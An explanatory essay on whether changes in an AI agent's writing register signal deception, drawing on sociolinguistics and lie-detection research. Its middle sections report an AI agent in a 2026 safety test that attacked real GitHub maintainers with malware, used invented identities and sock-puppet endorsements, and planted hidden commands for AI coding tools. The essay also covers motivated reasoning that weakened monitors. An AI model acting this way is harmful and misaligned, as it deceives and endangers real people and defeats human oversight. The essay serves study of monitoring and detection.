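# Shifts in an AI agent's writing register as evidence of deception

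## What register is, and when adapting it becomes deceptive

Register is the way language varies with situation, purpose and reader, as between a legal notice and a chat message. People switch registers many times a day, mostly without noticing. AI agents are language models that can also take actions, such as sending e-mails, placing orders and filing reports. The same agent may write tersely to a programmer and soothingly to a customer, and its operators usually want it to. But an agent may also change its tone, or the identity it writes under, because the change makes a false statement easier to believe. Researchers disagree about whether such a shift could serve as evidence of the deception.

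Suppose a company sells water pumps and uses an agent to run its deliveries. A pump due on Monday arrives on Thursday because the company's own scheduling software dropped the order. The contract gives the customer a refund for late delivery unless bad weather caused the delay. Three people ask the agent what happened. It tells the engineer who maintains the software, "Order 418 fell off Monday's list, 02:00 sync timed out. No retry until Wednesday." It tells the angry customer, "I'm sorry. Your pump should have reached you on Monday, and it didn't because our system lost the order. We owe you a refund." It tells the auditor who checks the company's refunds, "Delivery of order 418 took place three days after the contractual date. Cause: internal software fault. The refund clause applies." All three messages are honest, though they share almost no wording.

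### Register, style and persona

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, describe a register by the situation it is used in, the words and structures common in it, and the function that connects the two. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are present and interacting. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular, so news reports contain few of these. The fragments in the engineer's message also have a function, because she needs the time of the failure and can do without the apology.

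Registers differ more in how often they use common features than in individual words. Conversation and news both use nouns and pronouns, but conversation has more pronouns and news has more nouns. Biber and Conrad therefore insist on a representative sample of texts to describe a register. Anyone checking an agent needs one too, because one oddly formal e-mail means little unless it can be compared with the agent's ordinary e-mails.

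Style, in their account, consists of preferences that serve no such function and that readers associate with an author or a period. A pet phrase that the agent used in all three messages would be style, because it marks the writer across situations. The boundary between style and register is not sharp, though. In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Yang and Carpuat (2025) point out that language-technology research uses "style" loosely, for formality (which is closer to register) and even for positive or negative sentiment (which is arguably content). They also cite the linguist Jack Grieve's argument that "authors write in subtly different registers". If he is right, stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style used mainly to identify authors, partly measures register.

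A persona is the character or identity that a text presents as its author. It may come from training or an operator's instructions, or the model may invent it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the default persona of most language models as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The register changes twice across the three messages about the pump, but the persona stays the same.

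### Why people adapt to their listeners

In *Language style as audience design* (1984), Bell argued that speakers shift style mainly in response to who is listening. He calls all variation within one person's speech "style", so his theory covers much of what Biber and Conrad call register. The accepted explanation at the time, from the linguist William Labov, was that people speak more formally the more attention they pay to their speech. Bell's best evidence against it, which he recounts in *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, came from four New Zealand newscasters who read the news for two radio stations from the same studios. They pronounced "writer" like "rider" more often on the local community station than on the national station, which had a higher-status audience. The institution, the studio and the kind of text were the same, which left the audience as the plausible cause. Bell notes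 that other linguists have criticized the theory for arguing by elimination.

The theory ranks listeners by their distance from the speaker. The addressee has the most influence on the speaker's style, followed by the auditor, who is part of the conversation but not being addressed, and then the overhearer, who the speaker knows is there but is not part of the conversation. An eavesdropper has no influence, because the speaker does not know of them. By analogy, a monitor (a person or program that checks an agent's output) starts as an eavesdropper and becomes an overhearer once the agent has information that someone is reading. Speakers can also adapt to how they expect a listener to talk, even if the listener talks differently. Bell cites an experiment in which Thai speakers moved towards Chinese-influenced vowels with an ethnic Chinese listener, although she spoke standard Thai.

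Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the early 1970s, helps explain why speakers adjust how they talk. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, call it convergence when speakers become more like their listener, divergence when they accentuate the difference, and maintenance when they carry on as before. People converge because similarity tends to win approval and makes them easier to understand. They diverge to show that they belong to a different group, or to influence how the listener judges them. For example, a French speaker may use French words in her English so that listeners attribute a blunt remark to the language barrier. Too much convergence can sound patronising. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, keep these principles and extend the research to people's dealings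 with machines, though why people accommodate to machines at all is still unsettled.

Giles and Ogay distinguish the shift an observer can measure from the speaker's intent and from how the listener takes it, which limits what a monitor can infer from the shift alone. Their example is Catalonia at a time when custom reserved Catalan for conversations between Catalans. Castilian speakers who tried Catalan often got replies in Castilian. These replies counted as convergence because they were in the listener's own language, but their purpose was to keep the listener out of the group.

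Language models also shift register with their audience, at least on the surface. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates about whether AI has consciousness among agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, varying only a notice about who was observing. When the notice described university researchers as a passive audience, messages averaged 1,239 characters, against roughly 1,200 in the other four conditions. When it described researchers who were recording and evaluating everything, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose by 24.9 percent over the debate, against 17.7 percent for the passive audience. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo judged that the arguments stayed equivalent and that observation mainly added numbered lists and headings. The title overstates these results, because the difference between those two conditions was the only significant one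 in vocabulary, and agents under strict observation did not differ reliably from agents told that nobody was watching. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also use "adaptation" for a relation between input and output, without claiming that the model is aware of anything.

### When a shift becomes deceptive

Instrumental deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in order to achieve a goal. In the pump case, the agent does this with one false sentence, telling the customer that snow closed the depot until Wednesday. She believes it and drops her claim to a refund. The agent doesn't have to change its apology or its warm tone.

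The standard philosophical definition of deception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. It is unclear whether a language model intends or believes anything in that sense, so several researchers define deception without requiring intent or belief. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), adds that the false belief must change the receiver's behavior to the signaller's advantage.

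These definitions are usable but very wide. They cover even a stick insect, which systematically misleads birds to its own advantage. Smith and colleagues therefore borrow a scale from research on animals. The insect's camouflage is passive deception. When a dog whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, that is conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff is tactical deception, because she chooses it for what it will make her opponent think. Smith and colleagues want a detector to catch only the tactical kind.

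The dog and the poker player differ in how they respond when circumstances change. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, conditioning is the likelier explanation. Researchers can test an agent the same way by rerunning it with an altered prompt, such as one in which the contract makes no exception for weather. If the agent blames snow only when doing so would avoid the refund, it is fair to say that avoiding the refund was its goal. If it blames snow for every delay, whatever the contract says, it has only a bad habit. Having a goal in this sense means changing behaviour according to what would achieve the outcome, and it implies nothing about consciousness.

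The test is hard to apply. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. The summaries alone do not show whether the model planned to conceal its favouritism or had learned a reflex that attaches harsher words to certain applicants. Smith and colleagues would bet on the reflex because the training was so narrow.

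Several neighbours of deception lack one of its parts. Error is the simplest. If a faulty weather log had led the agent to report snow, the customer would believe the same false thing, but not as a means to anything. (Some philosophers would still call that deception. Many prefer "mislead" for the unintended cases.)

A speaker can adapt their register to persuade someone without creating a false belief. The linguist Nikolas Coupland recorded an assistant in a Cardiff travel agency with clients of different social classes. Bell calculated from the data that with lower-class clients she moved on average 55 percent of the way from her usual pronunciation to theirs. Bell thinks she converged so strongly because her job was to win business, which she could do without misleading anyone. Giles and Ogay similarly report that John Dean, counsel to President Nixon, matched the formality of the senators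 who questioned him in the Watergate hearings, presumably to sound convincing. He could have done this whether or not his testimony was true. The case is less clear when an AI agent writes in a customer's dialect, because she may conclude that the writer comes from her town. If the agent uses the dialect to produce that belief, it is deceiving her.

Tact can involve polite untruths or white lies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. In a polite untruth, such as a servant's "Madam is not at home", both sides understand the real meaning, which here is that she is not receiving visitors. A white lie is harmless but is meant to create a false belief. "Thank you for your patience" is a polite untruth when sent to an impatient customer, because nobody is fooled. Telling the customer "Your order was our top priority all week" when it wasn't is a white lie, because the customer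 is meant to believe it.

Role-play doesn't deceive customers if the company's website introduces its agent as Captain Pump, a cartoon sailor, and the agent then says "Ahoy". The case is less clear when only the operator knows about the role. Smith and colleagues looked at a test prompt that cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard hiding a security breach from the President. The model lied in character, but it also wrote stage directions about its own posture, which suggests that it was treating the prompt as fiction. After prompts like this, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify as Gemini again. That instruction was much less effective when the prompt simply stated that the model was Qwen, a Chinese competitor. Smith and colleagues suspect that such a prompt changes what the model treats as true about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" would be false without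 being a lie. A customer who never saw the prompt would still be wrong about whom she was dealing with, and the operator might be responsible.

### What can change with the reader

An agent can change its wording, its selection of facts, its claims and who it says it is from one reader to the next. The three honest messages about the pump differ mostly in wording and slightly in which facts they include. Only the engineer learns about the 02:00 timeout, because only she can use that information.

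An agent can deceive by selecting what to say, even if every sentence is true. Suppose it did snow on Monday, but the roads stayed open, and the agent writes to the customer, "We had heavy snow on Monday. Your pump is now on its way." Both statements are true, but together they falsely suggest that snow delayed the pump. Philosophers call this paltering. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. Mary, who had a date with him the night before, truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks.

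A false claim is easier to detect. Suppose the agent tells the customer and the auditor that snow closed the depot, but tells the engineer the real cause, a software fault, so that it can be fixed. Each message is plausible and in the right register for its reader, so the falsehood shows only when someone compares the engineer's message with the other two.

An agent can deceive by professing a false identity even when everything else it writes is true. It might write to the auditor as "Dana, depot supervisor" and confirm the correct delivery date. The auditor now thinks that a human has checked the record independently, and may look no further. The agent can also profess an identity without stating it. The encyclopedia's cases of deception include wearing a police uniform, booking a hotel room as "Dr." to pass for a physician, and making a true statement in a faked accent. A few typing errors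 and a complaint about the cold in the loading bay could suggest a human writer just as well, and the wording itself would then be deceptive.

There are four main views on what a monitor should watch. One is that deception leaves measurable marks in writing style, which the monitor should look for. The opposing view is that adapting to a reader is an ordinary skill, and that a monitor can't tell anything about honesty from style alone. A third is that the monitor should compare the claims an agent makes to different audiences. This check is also relevant to sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what its user wants to hear. The last is that the monitor should watch the persona the model is playing, because a change of character may explain a change in both its wording and its honesty.

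## Recorded cases of agents writing for a target

The pump company is a made-up example with simple facts. Real cases differ in who set the goal that a false message served and who chose the false identity behind it. The messages are mostly evidence about people if people chose both, but they are evidence about the agent if people set a harmless goal and the agent came up with the deception itself. The best-documented case of the second kind took place in July 2026, during a government safety test.

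### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to break into a range and retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag". According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 came from one long stretch of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

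AISI set the goal, but nobody told the agent either to deceive people or to avoid manipulating them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so the conditions differed from those of public use. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended route, which left the agent almost no permitted way to succeed. AISI doesn't think this mistake fully explains what happened, because agents also went outside the permitted limits in some runs with correct instructions.

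The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" after reading about the open internet access and the missing filters. AISI wrote that it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Both can be right, because the test conditions explain how the agent could reach real people but not why it lied to them.

In the most serious run, the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project that it wrongly believed was connected to the exercise. It submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, containing hidden malware. A pull request takes effect only if a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, approves it, so the agent needed a person to believe something false.

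The agent presented itself to the maintainers as a volunteer who had fixed a crash. "I did a quick self-review and believe this is ready to merge," it wrote, according to an excerpt from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces. It also e-mailed both maintainers under invented identities. Other messages were for machines. The agent posted a bug report whose visible text described a crash, as an ordinary user would, and whose hidden text was a set of commands for any AI coding tool that might process the report. It left the next AI agent a fake automated notice that the change had already been approved. The bug report is an odd case for Bell's theory because the agent wrote to two addressees in one text, using a different register for each.

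An outside developer became suspicious, ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent's tone then changed. It had earlier said modestly that it "believed" its work was ready, but now it wrote, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." It also protested, "I don't think your warning is fair", as quoted in Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). At another point, when a reviewer raised problems, it sounded contrite. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it called the problems an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to put the malicious code back. It also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

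Meanwhile a second account joined the discussion, apparently belonging to an unconnected developer. "I reviewed the code myself," it wrote, and reported finding no malware. The first account thanked it for the "independent verification". The same agent was writing as both. A summary of its reasoning includes a plan to post the endorsement a few minutes after the denial, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This is the best evidence in the case for what Smith and colleagues call tactical deception, because the agent chose the timing for what it would make readers think. (The published line is a summary of the reasoning, so the words may not be Mythos 5's own.)

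The endorsement worked like the message from "Dana, depot supervisor" in the pump example, except that Dana's message confirmed a true date and the endorsement supported a false claim. It was persuasive because it seemed to come from a second person. A maintainer who knew that one writer controlled both accounts would have given it no weight, however natural it sounded.

The maintainers never approved the change. The agent was still pressing them when it used up its text allowance and the run ended, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

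### What exposed the agent

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. On GitHub, the outside developer had tested the code and a maintainer had refused it. AISI does not report that writing style played a role in any of these events. To find the remaining cases, its staff scanned the transcripts of all runs automatically and had experts read them.

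Nobody was trying style-based detection, though, so the incident shouldn't count as a failure of that method. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the alert three days later came from general network monitoring. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of this and similar incidents in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. A program could easily have detected the mismatch between the agent's public statements and its own code.

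Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to Bot Mutiny, the company rated it as severe overall as a test it had disclosed in September, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It judged the overreach in the GitHub case somewhat milder than in that test, because the agent had tried permitted methods first, but it judged the dishonesty worse. Anthropic had not previously seen a model manipulate real people in this way, either in an incident or in its internal tests.

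Anthropic disclosed another case on 9 October. During a test, one of its Claude models filled in a Philadelphia police form with an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". A tip form leaves little room for an unusual tone, and the problem with this message was its content.

### Did the agent take its readers for real people?

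During the GitHub attack, Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas" and stated that they were simulated. If they had been characters planted by the organisers for the purpose, misleading them would have been part of the exercise. AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of this question on 23 October 2026, and both relied on replaying the incident with some of the facts changed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's investigation. An agent on a long task cannot keep its whole record in view, so it periodically condenses the record into a summary and continues from there. In the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, the investigators replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones, such as "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers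 were not among the authorised targets and that the attack would have consequences for real people.

The researchers let the model resume its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the responses to its actions. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person. Each model resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs.

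About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. It continued the attack anyway, in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 clarifications in place. They then added a section that told it outright not to attack. It still did so in three runs out of 25. (Preparing an attack counted as continuing it.)

Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

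The gap doesn't prove that the models were lying to either side. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, may carry over better to direct questions than to long and difficult tasks. Either way, a monitor could interview Mythos 5 about the maintainers, receive a correct and responsible answer, and learn almost nothing about what the agent would do next.

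#### The reasons Mythos 5 gave

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of reason it gave that they judged clearly invalid. The most common, at 90 percent, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 treated this as a sign of a planted target, but any human developer who uses the assistant might have such a file. Some reasons were circular, such as the claim that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only route left must be the intended one. In 12 percent, the model took dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although it went into service in June 2026.

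Two of the reasons concern how the maintainer wrote. Mythos 5 cited the mention of AI tools in the maintainer's profile (83 percent) and the friendly invitation to contribute (49 percent) as features that an exercise designer would have planted. Such invitations are standard in open-source software, where projects depend on volunteers, so the model mistook a normal feature of the register for a sign of fakery. A monitor that judges agents by their style could make the same mistake.

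All the invalid reasons supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion depends partly on whether it would allow the task to go ahead. A further experiment supports this. As an attack went on, Mythos 5 wrote more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. But another model, judging what Mythos 5 had observed along the way, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its tasks, but they call their evidence for this indirect.

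Motivated reasoning could mislead anyone who monitors an agent through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In the replayed runs where a model attacked, it explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in its chain of thought 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. Often it also wrote there that the target was simulated. In one example, Mythos 5 noted that a real user was active in a discussion, then described the set-up as "presumably staged". The chains of thought for the remaining attacks didn't mention such harm, so a monitor searching for an admission of it would have found nothing.

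Järviniemi and colleagues report that this had already weakened one safeguard. In the September case, Anthropic's offline monitor, which checks records after the event, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available model Fable 5 would have flagged the GitHub attack immediately. Both statements may be correct, since they concern different systems and incidents.

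#### Whether the behaviour is specific to one incident

To see how common such attacks are, AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Each scenario included a security exercise and an opportunity to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. None of the other six exceeded 8 percent. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs its reasoning included a statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

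The scenarios also recorded whether a model created a fake identity and whether it influenced a human reviewer. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 percent of its runs and influenced a reviewer in 6 percent. Most of its runs ended early because it reached the limit on how much text it could process, which may explain the lower figure. An agent has to set up a false identity before that identity can write to anyone, so a monitor that watches for new accounts could catch it before there is any message to analyse.

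Anthropic's replays used the transcript of the incident itself. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started from early points. The rate fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include the thought that its actions might harm real people. The same kind of information made little difference once the attack was under way. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2 percent of the later replays, and in 5 percent when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic tentatively calls this "momentum".

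The 13 percent does not necessarily conflict with AISI's finding that 16 clarifications changed nothing, because the two investigations intervened at different moments. In AISI's replays, the agent had already posted the booby-trapped bug report and was about to submit the malicious change, so they are closer to Anthropic's later replays. Anthropic also put the doubt into the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI put it into a summary that still contained the plan of attack. Neither set of replays copies the original exactly. Other models generated the responses, and AI classifiers sorted the results, which nobody could check completely by hand.

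Newer Anthropic models did much better in both investigations, but the two organisations explain this differently. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays, none of the newer models launched the attack more than 13 percent of the time. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. AISI notes that the newer models also wrote far more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of the simulated scenarios. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently elsewhere, so AISI would not credit the improvement to training. Its caution seems right, since neither investigation could separate the effect of training from that of recognising a test.

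### When people set out to persuade

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit differs in that people planned the deception. It took place on r/changemyview, a forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. In April 2025 the moderators disclosed that the university's researchers had spent several months posting comments there written by language models. Users had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

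The researchers set the goal of finding out how well the models could change people's minds. The models' drafts introduced the false identities, but the researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it. The moderators listed characters including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. "As a counsellor, I have seen this many times" is a claim to knowledge as well as a manner of speaking, and a reader who accepts it forms a false belief about the evidence. The people who approved the comment are responsible for that belief, whichever system wrote the draft.

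The experiment is informative about register because the researchers varied how the comments fitted their readers. Some comments responded only to the post. For others, a model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the comment could suit that person. A third group came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas, which brought its writing closer to the forum's manner. In a draft paper they later decided not to publish, the researchers reported that all three groups won deltas at several times the rate of human commenters, though the third group did least well.

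That last result is a reason, though a weak one, not to assume that false messages persuade because they blend in. The training may have affected the quality of the arguments as well as the tone. The draft also reported that no user had said they suspected AI was behind the accounts. As on GitHub, readers did not detect the deception from the style of the comments. It became known because the researchers told the moderators.

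### Evidence about register

The shift in the GitHub messages from friendly to indignant when the agent was caught is not necessarily a sign of deception. An honest volunteer whom a stranger accused of spreading malware might well deny it flatly, call the warning unfair and thank anyone who defended them. The published excerpts include no such volunteer for comparison. They are also few and short, and they come from an illustration of how the attack unfolded, so they can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5 writes like this when it has nothing to hide.

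The excerpts show that an agent can change its register and professed identity to serve a goal without anyone asking it to deceive. The evidence for why it did so comes from its plans and from the code, which contradicted what it wrote. Järviniemi and colleagues classified the models' actions, reasoning and answers, but did not measure the wording of the messages to the maintainers.

The Reddit experiment has the opposite strengths. It produced well over a thousand comments in three different versions, enough text for statistical work on style. But because people designed the versions, the differences between them don't show whether a model would adapt its register to a target on its own initiative. A detector that learned to pick out these comments might also be recognising AI writing in general rather than deception. Testing whether it detects deception would require honest comments by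 the same models on the same topics, without the invented life stories.

AISI's replay method could supply the comparison missing from the GitHub case. The same agent would submit a harmless change to a simulated project, and a simulated reviewer would wrongly accuse it of hiding malware. If its denials and protests read just like those of July, the change of tone was a response to being accused. If they differ consistently, a monitor could look for those differences.

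## The view that deception leaves marks in writing style

A monitor often has an agent's message but no independent record of the facts. If the pump company's agent blames snow for a late delivery, a monitor without a weather report or the scheduling logs cannot check the claim. It can still check the message's style, for example by counting words, because that requires only the text. Such a check takes little compute to run on every message and might pick up paltering, which misleads without any single sentence being false.

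A psychological argument also supports this view. People who lie choose their facts carefully, but few keep track of how often they use function words, the common grammatical words such as "I", "but" and "the" that appear in texts on any subject. In *Lying Words*, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003) proposed that a liar's state of mind may show in these words even when the story is convincing.

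The view is easiest to defend as a way of choosing what to investigate. Newman and colleagues describe how the FBI trains its agents to look for unexpected wording in written statements. One man accused of killing his wife kept writing "my wife and I" instead of "we". The wording didn't prove his guilt, but it gave the interrogator a reason to ask about the marriage. A monitor could use style in the same way, to decide which messages to check against the logs. The marks would only need to be more common in deceptive messages than in honest ones.

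### Why lying might change a person's wording

One proposed cause is mental load. Someone describing a real event can rely on memory, while a liar has to invent the event, keep it consistent and make it believable. Newman and colleagues expected this effort to make false stories simpler. They predicted that liars would use fewer "exclusive" words, such as "but", "except" and "without", which separate what happened from what did not, and more motion verbs, such as "walk" and "go", because plain actions are easy to string together. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) lists two more likely signs, fewer references to time and a lack of concrete detail.

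Liars may also distance themselves from what they say. Writing "I" ties the writer to a statement, and a person who knows the statement is false may avoid the word. A human clerk covering up the lost pump order might write "Snow affected the delivery" rather than "I checked the depot on Monday and it was shut." In emotional leakage, the liar's guilt or tension comes out in negative words such as "hate" or "worthless".

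These three effects are involuntary. In 1996, the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out interpersonal deception theory, which adds deliberate ones. In their theory, a liar in conversation watches the listener for signs of suspicion and adjusts. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) summarises the main strategies as falsification (saying something untrue), concealment (leaving facts out) and equivocation (staying vague). Listeners adapt as well. *On Lying and Being Lied To* (Hancock, Curry and colleagues, 2008) reports that, in 242 transcripts of text conversations, people wrote differently to a partner who was lying, although they did not know about the lies.

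The distinction matters to a monitor because involuntary marks should appear regardless of who is reading, while strategic adjustments should grow when the reader becomes suspicious and may disappear when the reader is trusting.

### Which causes could apply to a language model

Emotional leakage is the least likely to carry over to models, because it depends on guilt or fear, and nobody has shown that a model feels either when it writes something false. Distancing has a similar problem. A model could still reproduce both patterns without their causes, since it learned to write from human text, including text by and about liars. In that case, its "tells" might resemble those of fictional liars more than those of real ones.

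The mental load explanation also doesn't apply directly to language models, because a standard model does about the same amount of computation for each word of a false sentence as for each word of a true one. But an agent can copy the details of a true account from its records, such as the order number and the 02:00 timeout, whereas it has to invent the details of a false one or leave them out. False messages might therefore contain fewer checkable details. This cue would be unreliable, because language models can easily invent plausible details.

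Strategic adjustment is the best candidate because it requires only that the model's output changes with its goal and its reader. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training encourages one form of it by penalising outright falsehoods but mostly not vagueness or omission.

Some direct evidence suggests that the cues to human deception may not carry over to language models. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that when a language model rewrote people's statements, the result nearly always resembled a true account, whichever impression the researchers had asked for.

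### What studies of human liars found

Newman and colleagues tested their predictions on 568 statements from 287 students in five experiments. In three, students argued both for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, on video, by typing or by hand. In the fourth, they described people they liked and disliked, sometimes pretending to feel the reverse. In the fifth, a mock crime, half the students were told to take a dollar bill from a book and did so, and all the students then told an interrogator they hadn't taken it.

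A word-counting program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), measured 29 features of each statement. Overall, liars used fewer first-person pronouns and exclusive words, and more negative words and motion verbs, as the researchers had predicted. Liars also used fewer third-person pronouns, which the researchers had not expected. A formula combining these five categories correctly classified 67 percent of the abortion statements and 61 percent of all statements, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Human judges correctly classified 52 percent of the abortion statements and believed almost three quarters of the statements they read.

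Those figures overstate the formula's accuracy, because Newman and colleagues fitted it to the same statements they scored it on. They also ran a harder test. For each experiment, they built a formula from the other four and applied it to the one left out. Accuracy was 59, 59 and 67 percent on the three abortion experiments, 53 percent on the descriptions of friends and 48 percent on the mock crime. The last two results are no better than guessing, and the mock crime is the experiment most like an agent covering up what it has done.

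A meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues (2003), which pooled the results of many studies covering 158 deception cues of all kinds, gave the view little more support. Newman and colleagues report that liars in the meta-analysis came across as less forthcoming, less convincing and more tense, but that the average effect for self-references was close to zero. Twelve estimates of this effect averaged d = 0.01 and ranged from −0.91 to +0.86, where the effect size d is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation.

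Newman and colleagues called that average premature because some of the studies counted words like "I" and "me" while others counted sentences with the speaker as subject. But this difference in counting can't fully explain why results vary. Their own five experiments all counted words the same way, and truth-tellers still used far more first-person pronouns than liars in the typed abortion essays (d = 0.85) and slightly fewer in the mock crime (d = −0.24).

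*Are computers effective lie detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 44 studies, all of which had used software, and covered 79 cues. Most of the predictions held on average. Liars showed more signs of mental load, expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more from events and used fewer words for sights, sounds and other perceptions, but they did not sound more uncertain than truth-tellers. The overall effect was small, at 0.26 on a scale almost identical to d.

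#### How much a small effect can tell a monitor

If the scores of honest and deceptive messages on some cue form two bell curves of equal width, with peaks d standard deviations apart, the best cut-off is halfway between the peaks. It classifies a share Φ(d/2) of the messages correctly, where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to convert a d of 0.26 into an accuracy of 55.2 percent. Exclusive words, the best single cue in the five student experiments, had an average d of 0.54, which gives an accuracy of about 61 percent. An accuracy of 95 percent would need a d of about 3.3.

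Supporters can reply that detectors don't have to rely on one cue. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 classifiers, most of which combine many features, and found an average accuracy of 74.4 percent on evenly split sets of true and false statements. That is much better than unaided human judgement and equivalent to an effect size (d) of about 1.3. Trained people who code statements by hand achieve similar accuracy, which leads Loconte and colleagues to suspect a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent. More complex methods had barely improved accuracy. Large language models acting as judges were about one percentage point less accurate than older statistical classifiers, although the literature search ended in March 2025 and so missed the current models.

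Even 74 percent may be too high. Only 12 percent of the reports in the review used fully verifiable statements, such as descriptions of a video. Researchers tested only about a quarter of the classifiers on data from a different source than the training data, and accuracy on such data was nearly five points lower on average. Some earlier classifiers fell to chance when researchers moved them from detecting false opinions to detecting false intentions.

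#### Cues that change direction

In the chat conversations that Hancock and colleagues studied, liars used more sensory words than truth-tellers and referred to other people more. By contrast, liars used fewer sensory words in the pooled software studies, and the student liars used fewer third-person pronouns. In the chats, motivated liars avoided causal terms, while unmotivated ones used more negations.

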